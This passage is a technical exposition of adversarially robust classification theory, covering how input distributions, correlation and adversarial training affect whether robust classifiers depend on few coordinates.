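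However, g disagrees with f on every isolated input, meaning one where p(x) is above the threshold. Lange and Vasilyan therefore need a classifier with few isolated inputs as well as low noise sensitivity. They use the corrector to learn from data that a halfspace may fit only imperfectly. The usual method fits a polynomial and returns its sign, which can be very fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates has an ℓ2 boundary volume of 55% at ε = 0.01, because at least one coordinate is usually within 0.01 of zero.

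The algorithm adds constraints on noise sensitivity and isolation to the fitting step, rounds the polynomial to a classifier, and applies the corrector. The final classifier's error is within O(η) of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is O(ε + η). The algorithm runs in time n^Õ(1/η²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors, which is about the same as fitting without robustness. The guarantee covers Gaussian inputs and other log-concave distributions with similarly light tails.

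The corrector alone does not extend far beyond halfspaces. Suppose a classifier returns +1 only in the band between two parallel planes ε/100 apart. Noise moves almost every input in the band out of it, so the corrector flips every label in the band and leaves a constant classifier. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, point out this obstacle and avoid it with a different method. They consider all classifiers whose ℓ2 boundary volume is at most Kε for every ε, and call K the boundary profile.

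The new method fits a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, which stands roughly for distance to the boundary. At a = 0 the polynomial should predict the label. The main constraint is that Q must rise with a at least as fast as it can change when x moves:

‖∇ₓQ‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

If this held everywhere, then for any perturbation z of length at most ε we would have

Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(x + z, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε)

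The two outer values would bound how far an adversary could move the score, so there would be no need to search for the worst z, which is NP-hard for general polynomials. The algorithm keeps the average gap between the outer values at O(Kε) and then thresholds the score at a random level. An input is at risk only if the threshold falls between its two outer values, so the expected boundary volume is also O(Kε). Because the algorithm enforces the constraint only on average, it has to smooth the polynomial before thresholding.

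For Gaussian inputs, the resulting classifier has an error at most η above that of the best classifier with boundary profile K. The running time is n^Õ(K²/η² + K⁴ε²/η⁴). When Kε is at most of order η, the first term dominates. Lange and colleagues note that the running time then matches, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a known lower bound for a broad family of learning algorithms. That bound applies even to learners that ignore robustness.

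None of this limits the number of coordinates. Lange and colleagues list boundary profiles of O(1) for balls, O(√(log n)) for boxes and O(n^(1/4)) for convex sets in general, and sets of all three kinds can depend on every coordinate. The table compares the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversaries with the ℓ0 adversary on the Boolean cube.

| Adversary | What it penalises | Balanced classifiers it favours |
|---|---|---|
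| ℓ0, uniform bits | A few coordinates that can decide the label | Majority votes over many coordinates |
| ℓ2, Gaussian inputs | A large boundary, whatever its direction | Halfspaces in any direction; more generally, functions close to low-degree polynomials |
| ℓ∞, Gaussian inputs | A boundary that small shifts in many coordinates can cross together | The sign of one coordinate; among halfspaces, those with a few dominant weights |

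## How the input distribution changes the answer

The results for uniform bits and Gaussian inputs assume that the coordinates are independent and that inputs can fall anywhere in the space. Photographs and sentences satisfy neither assumption. The earlier argument that an adversary who can rewrite k coordinates can change the label that a k-junta gives still holds, because it applies to any input distribution. But the theorems that derive dependence on few coordinates from stability weaken or fail as we drop the assumptions one at a time.

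### Biased bits and other product distributions

Suppose first that the bits are independent but one value is rare, as ink is on a scanned page of text. We write 1 for the rare value, 0 for the common one, and p for the probability that each bit is 1.

The choice of p alone can determine whether a function is close to a junta. Majority on 10,001 bits is far from every small junta at p = 0.5. At p = 0.48, a typical string falls about 200 ones short of a majority, so the function returns 0 on all but about one string in 30,000 and is nearly constant. Friedgut (2026), in *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, credits Dinur and Safra with the observation that every monotone function is close to a junta for some value of p. The function's average output rises with p, and it rises steeply wherever the function is far from a junta. Because the average can't exceed 1,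 it can't rise steeply at every p.

When ones are very rare, a balanced function can be highly stable without being close to a small junta. For example, if each bit is 1 with probability p = 0.001, the function f that returns 1 when at least one of 693 bits is 1 has two equally likely outputs. Redrawing each bit with probability 0.02 changes the output of f on 1.4% of strings. At the same noise rate, the minimum for any balanced function is 1%, and the figure for majority on uniform bits is 6.4%. Yet f depends equally on all 693 bits, and a junta needs at least 86% of them to match f on 95% of strings. The number of bits needed grows in proportion to 1/p. The box classifier for Gaussian inputs works the same way, with "this coordinate exceeds the threshold" as the rare event. Bouyrie accordingly states Friedgut's junta theorem for a p that does not depend on n.

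Kindler and Safra's theorem for biased bits also weakens as p shrinks. It applies to functions whose output some polynomial of degree d predicts with a mean squared error of at most η, and it gives a junta of O(1/p^(4d)) bits. With d = 1, p = 0.01 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is 100 million bits.

Dinur, Filmus and Harsha (2024), in *Sparse juntas on the biased hypercube*, solved this problem by replacing juntas with a broader class. They call a sum of products of bits, such as y₁ + y₂y₃, a sparse junta if only a bounded number of its products equal 1 on an average input, even after we set any few bits to 1. The sum may still contain an enormous number of products. They proved that every Boolean function within η of a degree-d polynomial agrees with a rounded sparse junta on all but an O(η) fraction of inputs, where the constant in O(η) depends on d but not on p.

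For d = 1, the theorem allows single bits, ORs of up to about √η/p bits, and the negations of both. We cannot exclude the larger ORs because they can equal the sum of their bits on almost all strings. At p = 0.001, an OR of 100 bits differs from that sum only when two or more of the bits are 1, which happens on 0.5% of strings.

However, the theorem covers few useful classifiers when p is small. Dinur and colleagues also showed that every function it covers is close to constant, with an error of at most order p plus a power of η. This conclusion does not apply to the balanced OR of 693 bits, because about 31% of its variance lies on sets of two or more bits. The OR is still stable because most of that 31% lies on small sets.

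Li and Mossel (2025) treat product distributions in general, for polynomials in which no variable is squared. Suppose that a fraction w of the function's variance lies outside its linear terms, and that noise leaves each coordinate with correlation ρ to its old value. The correlation between the old and new outputs is then at most

(1 − w)ρ + wρ²

A very stable function must therefore be nearly linear, but it may still give some weight to every coordinate. Li and Mossel apply this to hierarchical functions, which apply non-linear functions to separate groups of inputs and then feed the outputs into further non-linear functions. If the intermediate outputs are +1 or −1, each layer multiplies the lost correlation, 1 − ρ, by at least 1 + wρ. Deep hierarchies are so sensitive to noise that Li and Mossel can deduce a lower bound on how hard they are to learn by gradient descent.

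### A fixed number of ones

Now suppose every input has the same number of ones. Mathematicians call the set of such inputs a slice of the cube. The bits are no longer independent, since a one in one place makes ones elsewhere slightly less likely. Flipping a single bit would take the input out of the slice, so influence on a slice measures the effect of swapping two bits.

Wimmer proved a version of Friedgut's theorem for slices, which are sets of inputs with the same number of ones. As *Orthogonal basis for functions over a slice of the Boolean hypercube* (2014) states it, a function with total influence I is η-close to a junta on about (1/p)^O(I/η) coordinates, where p is the share of ones. This bound has the same form as Friedgut's when half of the bits are ones, but the base rises from 2 to 100 when 1% are ones.

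The exact theorems also hold, under a similar condition, on the slice, which is the set of n-bit strings with a fixed number of ones. *Boolean constant degree functions on the slice are juntas* (2018) shows that a Boolean function of degree d on the slice depends on a number of coordinates that does not grow with n. *Junta threshold for low degree Boolean functions on the slice* (2022) gives the condition as at least C^d ones and at least C^d zeros, for some constant C. For strings that are half ones, *A Near-Optimal Polynomial Distance Lemma Over Boolean Slices* (2025) lowers the bound to O(d·2^d) coordinates, which is within a constant factor of Nisan and Szegedy's bound for the full cube.

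The theorems need enough ones because they fail on strings with exactly one 1. The sum of the bits in the left half of such a string is 1 if the 1 lies there and 0 otherwise, so it is a Boolean function of degree 1 that depends on half of the coordinates. Filmus (2014), in *Friedgut-Kalai-Naor theorem for slices of the Boolean cube*, found a milder version of this effect for Boolean functions that are close to linear. These functions are close to dictators when the share of ones is moderate. When the share is near 0 or 1, he could guarantee only that they are close to juntas, because the maximum of a few rare bits is nearly the same as their sum.

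On a slice, where every image has the same number of white pixels, it can also be unclear which pixels a classifier ignores. Suppose exactly 100 of 784 pixels are white in every image. The number of white pixels among the first ten then equals 100 minus the number among the other 774. If a classifier tests whether at least five of the first ten are white, we can compute its label from those ten alone or from the other 774 alone. A majority vote over all the pixels gives the same answer on every image, so it depends on none of them.

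### Copies of one bit

Input bits are most strongly correlated when they are exact copies of each other. If a single fair coin toss sets all 10,001 bits, the only possible inputs are all +1 and all −1. A dictator, majority and parity agree on both, so all three are at distance zero from a 1-junta, but they respond very differently to changes in the input.

| | Dictator | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
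| Error in predicting the coin toss | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Well-chosen flips needed to change the label | 1 | 5,001 | 1 |
| Chance that the label changes if each bit flips with probability 0.01 | 1% | almost 0 | 50% |

A classifier is close to a junta, a function of few input features, if the two agree on most inputs drawn from the distribution. An adversary, however, can change those inputs into ones that never occur. With independent uniform bits, every string is possible, so agreement on most inputs also limits how much the two functions can differ after an attack. If flipping any one bit produces a string that never occurs, agreement on the original inputs implies nothing about how the functions compare after even one flip.

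The choice of noise matters for the same reason. *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes* (Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues, 2026) uses noise suited to correlated inputs, which erases each coordinate with probability δ and then redraws the erased coordinates from their distribution given the ones that remain. When every coordinate is a copy of the same bit, a single remaining coordinate determines all the others, so this noise almost never changes the input. A dictator, majority and parity therefore all appear almost perfectly stable under it, although one flip is enough to change the label that a dictator or parity gives.

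Copying a bit many times is the simplest error-correcting code, and a majority vote decodes it. This redundancy lets a robust classifier use far fewer coordinates. On independent uniform bits, a balanced classifier needs roughly 10,000 coordinates to keep its label on 84% of inputs when an adversary flips ten bits. When the coordinates are all copies of one bit, a majority vote over 21 of them keeps its label on every input. This vote ignores 9,980 coordinates, but it still has to use more than twice as many as the adversary can flip.

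The same reasoning applies to other codes. Suppose any two possible inputs with different labels differ in at least m coordinates. A classifier that returns the label of the nearest possible input then still gives the correct label after any change to fewer than m/2 coordinates. Redundancy in the data makes this robustness possible, but a classifier benefits only if it uses enough of the redundant coordinates.

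Without redundancy, even a small share of the coordinates can eventually control any monotone classifier. Suppose that the coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Friedgut had conjectured, and Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved in 2026, that some coalition of at most

Cn / (η log n)

coordinates can force one of the two outputs with probability at least 1 − η. The coalition must choose its values before the other coordinates are drawn, and C is a universal constant. Friedgut has since published a shorter proof, which ChatGPT wrote and he lightly edited.

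In the shorter proof, a small random share of the coordinates take an extreme value, 0 or 1, and the mix gradually changes from all zeros to all ones. The classifier's average output rises by at most 1 as the mix changes, so its total influence is low for some mix. Friedgut's junta theorem then gives a small set of coordinates that can force an output under that mix. Adding a small random share of the other coordinates to this set, all set to the favourable extreme, has the same effect when the remaining inputs are uniform.

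The coalition may be able to force only one output. For example, if a classifier returns 1 when every coordinate is at least 1/n, a single coordinate can force the output 0, but no small coalition can force the output 1. The bound may also be useful only for very large inputs. With C = 1 and η = 0.05, it is below n only when n exceeds about 485 million. By contrast, if every coordinate is a copy of the same bit, no coalition of fewer than half the coordinates can change a majority vote, however large n is.

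### Partial correlation

Some of the theory extends to weakly correlated inputs. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (Koehler, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2023) extends the Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem to Markov random fields in which each coordinate interacts directly with only a few neighbours and correlations fade with distance.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues cover a large class of Ising models, in which pairs of bits tend to agree or disagree with adjustable strength. When the interactions are weak enough, a function whose noise sensitivity at δ is at most η is close to a polynomial of degree about log(1/η)/δ. This bound on degree does not by itself limit the number of coordinates. Their main condition is that any function that varies much overall must also vary when we redraw single coordinates, even after we fix any set of the others. Copied bits violate this condition because the other copies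 determine each bit.

Correlation also changes the result for an ℓ∞ adversary. In this example, the input has 10,000 standard Gaussian coordinates and every pair has the same correlation c, so each coordinate is partly a copy of one shared variable. The table shows the boundary volume of the equal-weight halfspace for different values of c, at a budget of ε = 0.01. A halfspace that uses only one coordinate has a boundary volume of 0.8% for every c.

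| Correlation c | ℓ∞ boundary volume of the sign of the sum | Coordinates that predict its label on 95% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | about 9,800 |
| 0.01 | 7.9% | about 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | about 350 |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | about 40 |

The adversary can move the sum by at most 100 under either distribution. With independent coordinates, the sum's standard deviation is also 100, but with c = 0.1 it is about 3,200, because the shared variable pushes all the coordinates in the same direction. A modest correlation therefore makes the halfspace robust without changing its weights.

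As c rises, the halfspace also becomes close to a small junta. This is consistent with a link between ℓ∞ robustness and dependence on few coordinates, but both the robustness and the closeness to a junta come from redundancy in the data. At c = 0.1, any 350 of the 10,000 coordinates are enough to approximate the classifier, which still gives all of them the same weight. We therefore can't infer from either property that the classifier ignores most of its input.

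### Data with gaps

A small shift can change a label only if it moves the input across a decision boundary, and some input distributions have wide gaps where the boundary can go. For example, if every coordinate is +1 or −1 and the ℓ∞ budget is below 1, the adversary cannot change any coordinate's sign. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 can then apply any Boolean function and have a boundary volume of zero.

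If the input coordinates are independent, uniform ±1 bits, a classifier can depend on all of them and still be perfectly robust to small ℓ∞ perturbations. One example is the classifier that rounds each coordinate to the nearest bit and computes the parity. Small perturbations don't change the rounded bits, and a classifier that ignores even one bit predicts parity no better than a coin toss. With 10,000 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and ε = 0.01, the same parity classifier fails on almost every input, because some coordinate nearly always lies within 0.01 of zero, where a perturbation can flip its rounded bit and therefore the parity.

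*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses gaps between possible input values to show that a robust classifier may have to be more complex than an accurate one. In its first construction, the true label is +1 or −1, and each coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. For 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.5, the error rates are as follows.

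| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| Sign of the sum of three coordinates | 48.5% | 87% |
| Sign of the sum of all coordinates | 2.3% | almost 100% |
| Majority after rounding each coordinate | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The adversary can shift a weighted sum by half the total of its absolute weights, but the label shifts it on average by at most 2% of that total. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier's error under attack stays above a fixed positive number as n grows. He also proved that, for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, the error under attack must approach 100% as the ordinary error approaches zero.

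The linear classifier that best resists the attack here uses a single coordinate and is nearly useless. Rounding produces a classifier that is both accurate and robust because it uses all the coordinates. Nakkiran concludes that restricting ourselves to simple classifiers can create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness that the task itself does not require.

Rounding adds little complexity, so he also gave a construction in which the extra complexity is enormous. Let z be a random string of n bits, and let g be a Boolean function that takes exponential time to predict noticeably better than chance. The input consists of z and one extra coordinate, equal to ε·g(z), and the correct label is g(z). An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate. An adversary with budget ε can set that coordinate to zero on every input, so a robust classifier must compute g(z) from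 z.

Here the accurate classifier needs only one coordinate, but the robust one needs many more. The robust classifier cannot be close to a junta on a small share of the bits, because a table with 2^k entries can compute a k-junta, and such a table would make g too easy to predict.

Nakkiran's full version of this construction makes each coordinate, taken alone, uniform between 0 and 1. It stores each bit of z as a difference of 0 or ½ between two coordinates (wrapping around at 1), and stores the label in differences of only 2ε. For small ε, the adversary can hide the differences that store the label but not those that store z. A dataset can therefore have gaps that don't appear in the histogram of any single coordinate.

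These constructions prove only that such tasks exist. Nakkiran thinks a function as hard as g is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that only needs to be hard for neural networks of a given size. His results also concern the complexity of a robust classifier, not the difficulty of learning one.

### Data confined to a small region

If an image has n independent pixels, no balanced classifier can withstand changes to many more than √n of them. Pal and colleagues studied what the data must be like for a classifier to do better. They call a distribution localised if it puts nearly all of its probability in a region that takes up a small fraction of the volume of the set of all possible images.

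Suppose that some classifier has a robust error of at most η against an adversary who can change r of n pixels. Pal and colleagues proved that for at least one class, all but a fraction η of the images lie in a region of volume at most

C · e^(−r²/n)

Here 1/C is the volume of the images to which the classifier gives a different label. The proof uses Talagrand's theorem to show that when r is well above √n, the images within r changes of a different label fill nearly the whole space. The classifier can be robust only on the remaining images.

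The condition is weak when the budget is small. With 784 pixels and r = 8, the exponential factor is 0.92, which allows the class to fill almost the whole space. With r = 56, the factor is 0.018. Pal and colleagues argue that ImageNet must be localised because people can still classify its photographs after a few pixels change, though they note that the parameters are unknown. For greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, where √n is 224, tolerance of 20 changed pixels would imply almost nothing about the data, while tolerance of 1,000 would make the factor about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

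Confining the inputs to a small volume is not enough for robustness. If we darken uniformly random 784-pixel images so that every value lies between 0 and ½, the images occupy only a fraction 2^−784 of the space. But an ℓ0 adversary needs to change just as many pixels as before, so classifying the darkened images robustly is no easier.

The regions for different classes must also be far apart. Pal and colleagues proved that a classifier with a robust error of at most η + γ exists if each class has a region that contains all but a fraction η of the class's images, and at most a fraction γ of the class's images lie within 2r changes of another class's region. This classifier gives each class's label to every image within r changes of that class's region, with adjustments where these enlarged regions overlap. It is the nearest-input decoder from error-correcting codes, with regions in place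 of single strings. The theorem also holds for any other distance, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It does not involve the number of coordinates a classifier uses.

### Photographs and the choice of basis

Natural images depart from the theorems' assumptions in several of these ways. Neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface under the same light, so they have nearly the same value, and results that assume weak correlation are unlikely to apply. Photographs also occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Drawing every pixel independently produces static, and Pal and colleagues note that an image drawn at random is extremely unlikely to look natural.

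This redundancy makes it easy for a classifier to be close to a junta. A photograph is usually still recognisable if we keep only every second pixel in each direction. A classifier that uses only those pixels is a junta on a quarter of the original pixels. It may agree on nearly every photograph with a classifier that uses all the pixels, whether or not either is robust.

The number of coordinates a classifier uses also depends on how we describe the image. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image of n pixels as a weighted sum of n wave patterns, ranging from uniform brightness to a fine checkerboard. The n weights are the image's spatial-frequency coefficients. The classifier that tells day from night by average brightness depends on only one of these coefficients, while a classifier that tests one pixel depends on nearly all of them.

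This difference matters in an experiment by Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), described in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image to indicate its class. They chose the patterns from the lowest spatial frequencies, which they found to align closely with natural images, and rounded them so that each pattern lightened or darkened every pixel by the same small amount.

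When the change was 8 on the usual 255-step brightness scale, a network with standard training classified the altered images almost perfectly. Its accuracy was no better than guessing on the original images, and close to zero when the patterns indicated the wrong classes. The network therefore relied on the patterns and ignored the original content. It used very few features if they are counted as spatial frequencies, although each pattern covered every pixel. The experiment does not show how many pixels the network needed to identify a pattern, and a small patch might have been enough.

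Changing the basis can also change how far an adversary can move each feature. The transform is a rotation, so it makes no difference to an ℓ2 adversary. But an ℓ∞ adversary who can shift each of 784 pixels by 0.1 can move the average-brightness coefficient by 2.8, which is 28 times the limit for any one pixel. For Gaussian data with correlated pixels, a suitable rotation followed by rescaling makes the new coordinates independent. The Gaussian junta theorem then applies to an adversary who shifts those coordinates slightly, but it does not apply directly to one who shifts pixels.

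Spatial frequency is unrelated to the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, despite the shared name. The cosine transform breaks an image into spatial frequencies, which measure how quickly brightness varies across it. The Boolean expansion is of the classifier instead, and its degree doesn't depend on where the pixels are. For example, a score that adds up pixels with weights in a fine checkerboard pattern responds mainly to high spatial frequencies, yet its degree is only 1. Rearranging the pixels in the same way in every image, and rewiring the classifier to match, would change the images' spatial frequencies but not the classifier's degree.

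## Why adversarial training removes weakly predictive inputs

Under an ℓ∞ attack, a coordinate is useful to a classifier only if its signal about the label is too strong for the adversary's shift to cancel. For linear classifiers on Gaussian data with independent noise, this gives an exact rule for which coordinates to drop, and weaker versions of the rule hold for some neural networks. The classifier may keep only a few coordinates if most are weakly predictive, but it should keep them all if all are strongly predictive.

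### Thresholding with two Gaussian classes

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let each coordinate xᵢ equal yμᵢ plus independent standard Gaussian noise. The larger |μᵢ| is, the better xᵢ predicts the label. A linear classifier returns the sign of w·x, a weighted sum of the coordinates.

1. The classifier is right when y(w·x) is positive. Without an attack, this quantity is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the Euclidean length of w.
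2. As in the earlier halfspace calculation, an ℓ∞ adversary with budget ε can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. The robust accuracy is therefore Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂).
3. Each weight should have the same sign as μᵢ. The numerator is then the sum of |wᵢ|(|μᵢ| − ε). A coordinate with |μᵢ| ≤ ε cannot raise the numerator, and any weight on it raises the denominator, so its best weight is zero.
4. For the other coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |μᵢ| − ε.

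The best weights and the resulting robust accuracy are therefore

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) · max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)

robust accuracy = Φ( √( Σ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) )

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) describes the best ℓ∞-robust linear classifier in terms of soft-thresholding, which moves each μᵢ toward zero by ε and sets it to zero if |μᵢ| is at most ε. If no coordinate has |μᵢ| above ε, no classifier does better than guessing.

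Non-linear classifiers cannot do better on this data. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved this in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, using an attack that shifts every input in a class by the same amount. In each coordinate, the adversary moves the input against its label by |μᵢ| or ε, whichever is smaller. A coordinate with |μᵢ| ≤ ε then has the same distribution in both classes, regardless of the label, so it cannot help predict it. The attacked inputs still form two Gaussian classes, and the best possible accuracy at telling them apart, even for a classifier designed for this attack, equals the robust accuracy above.

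### One strong input and a hundred weak ones

Suppose ε = 0.25, the first coordinate has mean 1, and 100 others have mean 0.2. The standard classifier uses the means as weights. Without an attack, it classifies 98.7% of inputs correctly, largely because the weak coordinates are informative together. The attack lowers the average of y(w·x) from 5 to −0.25, and accuracy falls to about 45.5%, which is worse than chance.

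The robust classifier drops all 100 weak coordinates and returns the sign of x₁, so it is a 1-junta. It has 84.1% clean accuracy and 77.3% robust accuracy. The table shows how the best weights change as the budget grows.

| Budget ε | Weight of the strong coordinate | Weight of each weak one | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of the standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
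| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 98.4% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 97.0% | 83.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 45.5% |

If the budget stays the same but there are 100 coordinates, all with mean 0.5, then each mean exceeds ε by 0.25 and the robust classifier weights all 100 equally. Its robust accuracy is 99.4%, compared with 78.5% if it used only ten coordinates and 59.9% if it used only one. The robust classifier in the first example is therefore sparse only because that example has weak inputs.

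This second classifier is the equal-weight halfspace, which did badly against the ℓ∞ adversary when the inputs were centred on the decision boundary. Here the two classes lie on opposite sides of the boundary, on average five standard deviations from it, and the attack can move an input only half that distance.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give two problems that are equally easy without an attack but differ greatly in difficulty with one. In the first, all d coordinates have mean 6/√d. In the second, one coordinate has mean 6 and the rest have mean zero. The adversary can shift each coordinate by up to 6/√d, which is 0.06 when there are 10,000 coordinates. Under this attack, no classifier beats guessing on the first problem, while the robust classifier for the second errs on about one input in 700 million.

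An ℓ2 adversary doesn't cause this thresholding. It lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₂, so the robust accuracy is Φ(w·μ/‖w‖₂ − ε), and the best weights are still the means. Dobriban and colleagues point out that when the two classes are equally common, the classifier that is best without an attack is also the most robust. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the non-robust features in the ℓ∞ case to a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the norm that governs the data.

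We can also impose sparsity directly. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) compress each image to a few numbers, each computed from a small subset of the pixels, and classify those numbers. For a linear classifier, they prove that no ℓ∞ attack can change the label if the score's margin exceeds ε times the ℓ1 norm of the combined pixel weights. Sparse weights can reduce both that norm and the margin. In the example with 100 equally strong coordinates, using only ten, with ‖w‖₂ fixed at 1, cuts the ℓ1 norm from 10 to 3.2, but it also cuts the average margin from 5 to 1.6 and makes the classifier less robust.

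### Correlated noise and unequal classes

The rule that drops coordinates with |μᵢ| ≤ ε assumes that the noise is independent across coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have means 1 and 0, and their noise has correlation 0.9. The second coordinate alone is useless for predicting the label. But its noise is largely the same as the noise in the first, so a classifier can use the second coordinate to subtract much of the noise from the first. This raises clean accuracy from 84.1% to 98.9%.

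Dan and colleagues give a formula for the best robust classifier under any covariance. With ε = 0.1, this classifier weights the two coordinates in the ratio 0.81 to −0.71 and reaches 96.9% robust accuracy, compared with 81.6% for a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. It thus relies heavily on the second coordinate, whose mean is zero in both classes. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, we can't tell whether a robust image classifier should use a pixel just from how well that pixel alone predicts the label.

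If one class is rarer than the other, the best weights for independent noise stay the same, but the decision threshold moves. Dobriban and colleagues found that robustness amplifies the effect of class imbalance. In the example with one strong and 100 weak coordinates, suppose that only 10% of inputs are positive and there is no attack. The standard classifier labels 96% of the positive inputs correctly. The classifier that is best for ε = 0.25 labels only 32% of them correctly, because it uses only one coordinate and so depends more on the class frequencies.

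### A trade-off between accuracy and robustness

The best-known example of this mechanism is in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In its data model, the first coordinate equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further coordinates equals ηy plus independent standard Gaussian noise, where η is small. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first coordinate alone gives 95% accuracy, while the sign of the average of the others gives 99.9%.

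Their theorem says that if a classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of at least 2η is at most

pδ/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% for a classifier with 99% standard accuracy and at most 76% for one with 96%.

In the proof, the adversary shifts every weak coordinate by 2η against the label, so that together they look exactly like the weak coordinates of the other class. A positive input whose first coordinate is right then becomes indistinguishable from an ordinary negative input whose first coordinate is wrong. With these numbers, inputs whose first coordinate is wrong make up 5% of ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy mislabels at most a fifth of them. The attacked inputs that look like them have the opposite label, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of those right. Since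 the first coordinate is right on 95% of inputs, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and it is lower if the classifier makes some of its errors on other inputs.

With a budget of η, the adversary can shift the means of the weak coordinates to zero in both classes, which makes those coordinates useless. No classifier's robust accuracy can then exceed p. With a budget of 2η, the adversary can make the weak coordinates indicate the wrong class, so a classifier that relies on them does far worse than one that ignores them.

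Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method matters for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes by a margin. When η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, ordinary training gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p both with and without an attack, the same as using the first coordinate alone.

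This result follows from several choices in the model. The strong coordinate takes only the values +1 and −1, so an attack with a budget below 1 cannot change its sign. Every other coordinate is weak compared with the budget. The only strong coordinate is sometimes wrong, so no classifier can be both robust and very accurate. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge this last assumption. If there were five independent coordinates like the strong one, a majority vote among them would be right on 99.9% of inputs, with or without an attack. The trade-off would almost disappear, and the robust classifier would use five coordinates instead of one.

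Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold. They also obtained a robust classifier without adversarial training by training a standard one on only the well-correlated pixels.

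Some weak correlations arise by chance because the training set is small. Suppose one coordinate has mean 1 and 10,000 others are pure noise, and we estimate the means from 100 examples. The estimates for the noise coordinates are typically off by about 0.1. If we use all the estimates as weights, these errors add up and clean accuracy is only about 54%. Soft-thresholding at ε = 0.25 removes nearly 99% of the noise coordinates and raises clean accuracy to about 80%. This may help explain why Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training data are scarce, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank with more data, and on the full training sets adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

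### Training steps in one-layer networks

Adversarial training minimises a loss, not the error rate itself. For a one-layer network, the loss on an example usually has the form g(−y(w·x)), where g is an increasing function. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation turns it into

g( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x) )

In the Gaussian model, this loss leads to the same thresholding rule. For any fixed ‖w‖₂, the expected loss is smallest when w·μ − ε‖w‖₁ is largest, so the best direction for w does not depend on g.

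Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to data that need not be Gaussian in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. They assume that g is convex as well as non-decreasing. This assumption holds for the logistic and hinge losses. They also shift each coordinate so that its averages in the two classes are aᵢ and −aᵢ, and call |aᵢ| the coordinate's strength. This strength plays the role of |μᵢ|.

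The theorem describes the average effect of one step of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, taken on an adversarially perturbed example. The results below assume that the learning rate is 1 and that coordinate i is independent of the other coordinates once the label is known. The average slope of the loss at the perturbed examples, written ḡ′, is never negative.

- If wᵢ is zero, the step changes it on average by ḡ′aᵢ, which moves it in the direction that helps to predict the label.
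- If wᵢ is not zero, the step changes its absolute value on average by at most ḡ′(sign(wᵢ)aᵢ − ε), provided the step is small enough not to carry it past zero.

A non-zero weight on a coordinate with strength below ε therefore shrinks on average as long as ḡ′ is positive, even if the weight has the right sign. A weight with the wrong sign shrinks faster. The first result means that a weak coordinate's weight does not settle at exactly zero. Training repeatedly moves it slightly away from zero and then back.

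The formula comes from the gradient of the adversarial loss. On a single example, the step changes wᵢ by g′ · (yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)), where g′ is the slope of the loss. If the slope did not depend on xᵢ, the average change would be ḡ′(aᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ)). But g is convex, so the slope is larger on examples where coordinate i pushes the score towards the wrong label. This reduces the weight's average growth, so the theorem gives an upper bound instead of an equation.

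Chalasani and colleagues prove the theorem more generally for groups of coordinates that are independent of the rest given the label. But for a group, it bounds only a weighted average of the changes, so some weak weights in the group could still grow. The theorem also covers only a single training step, so it does not determine the weights at the end of training.

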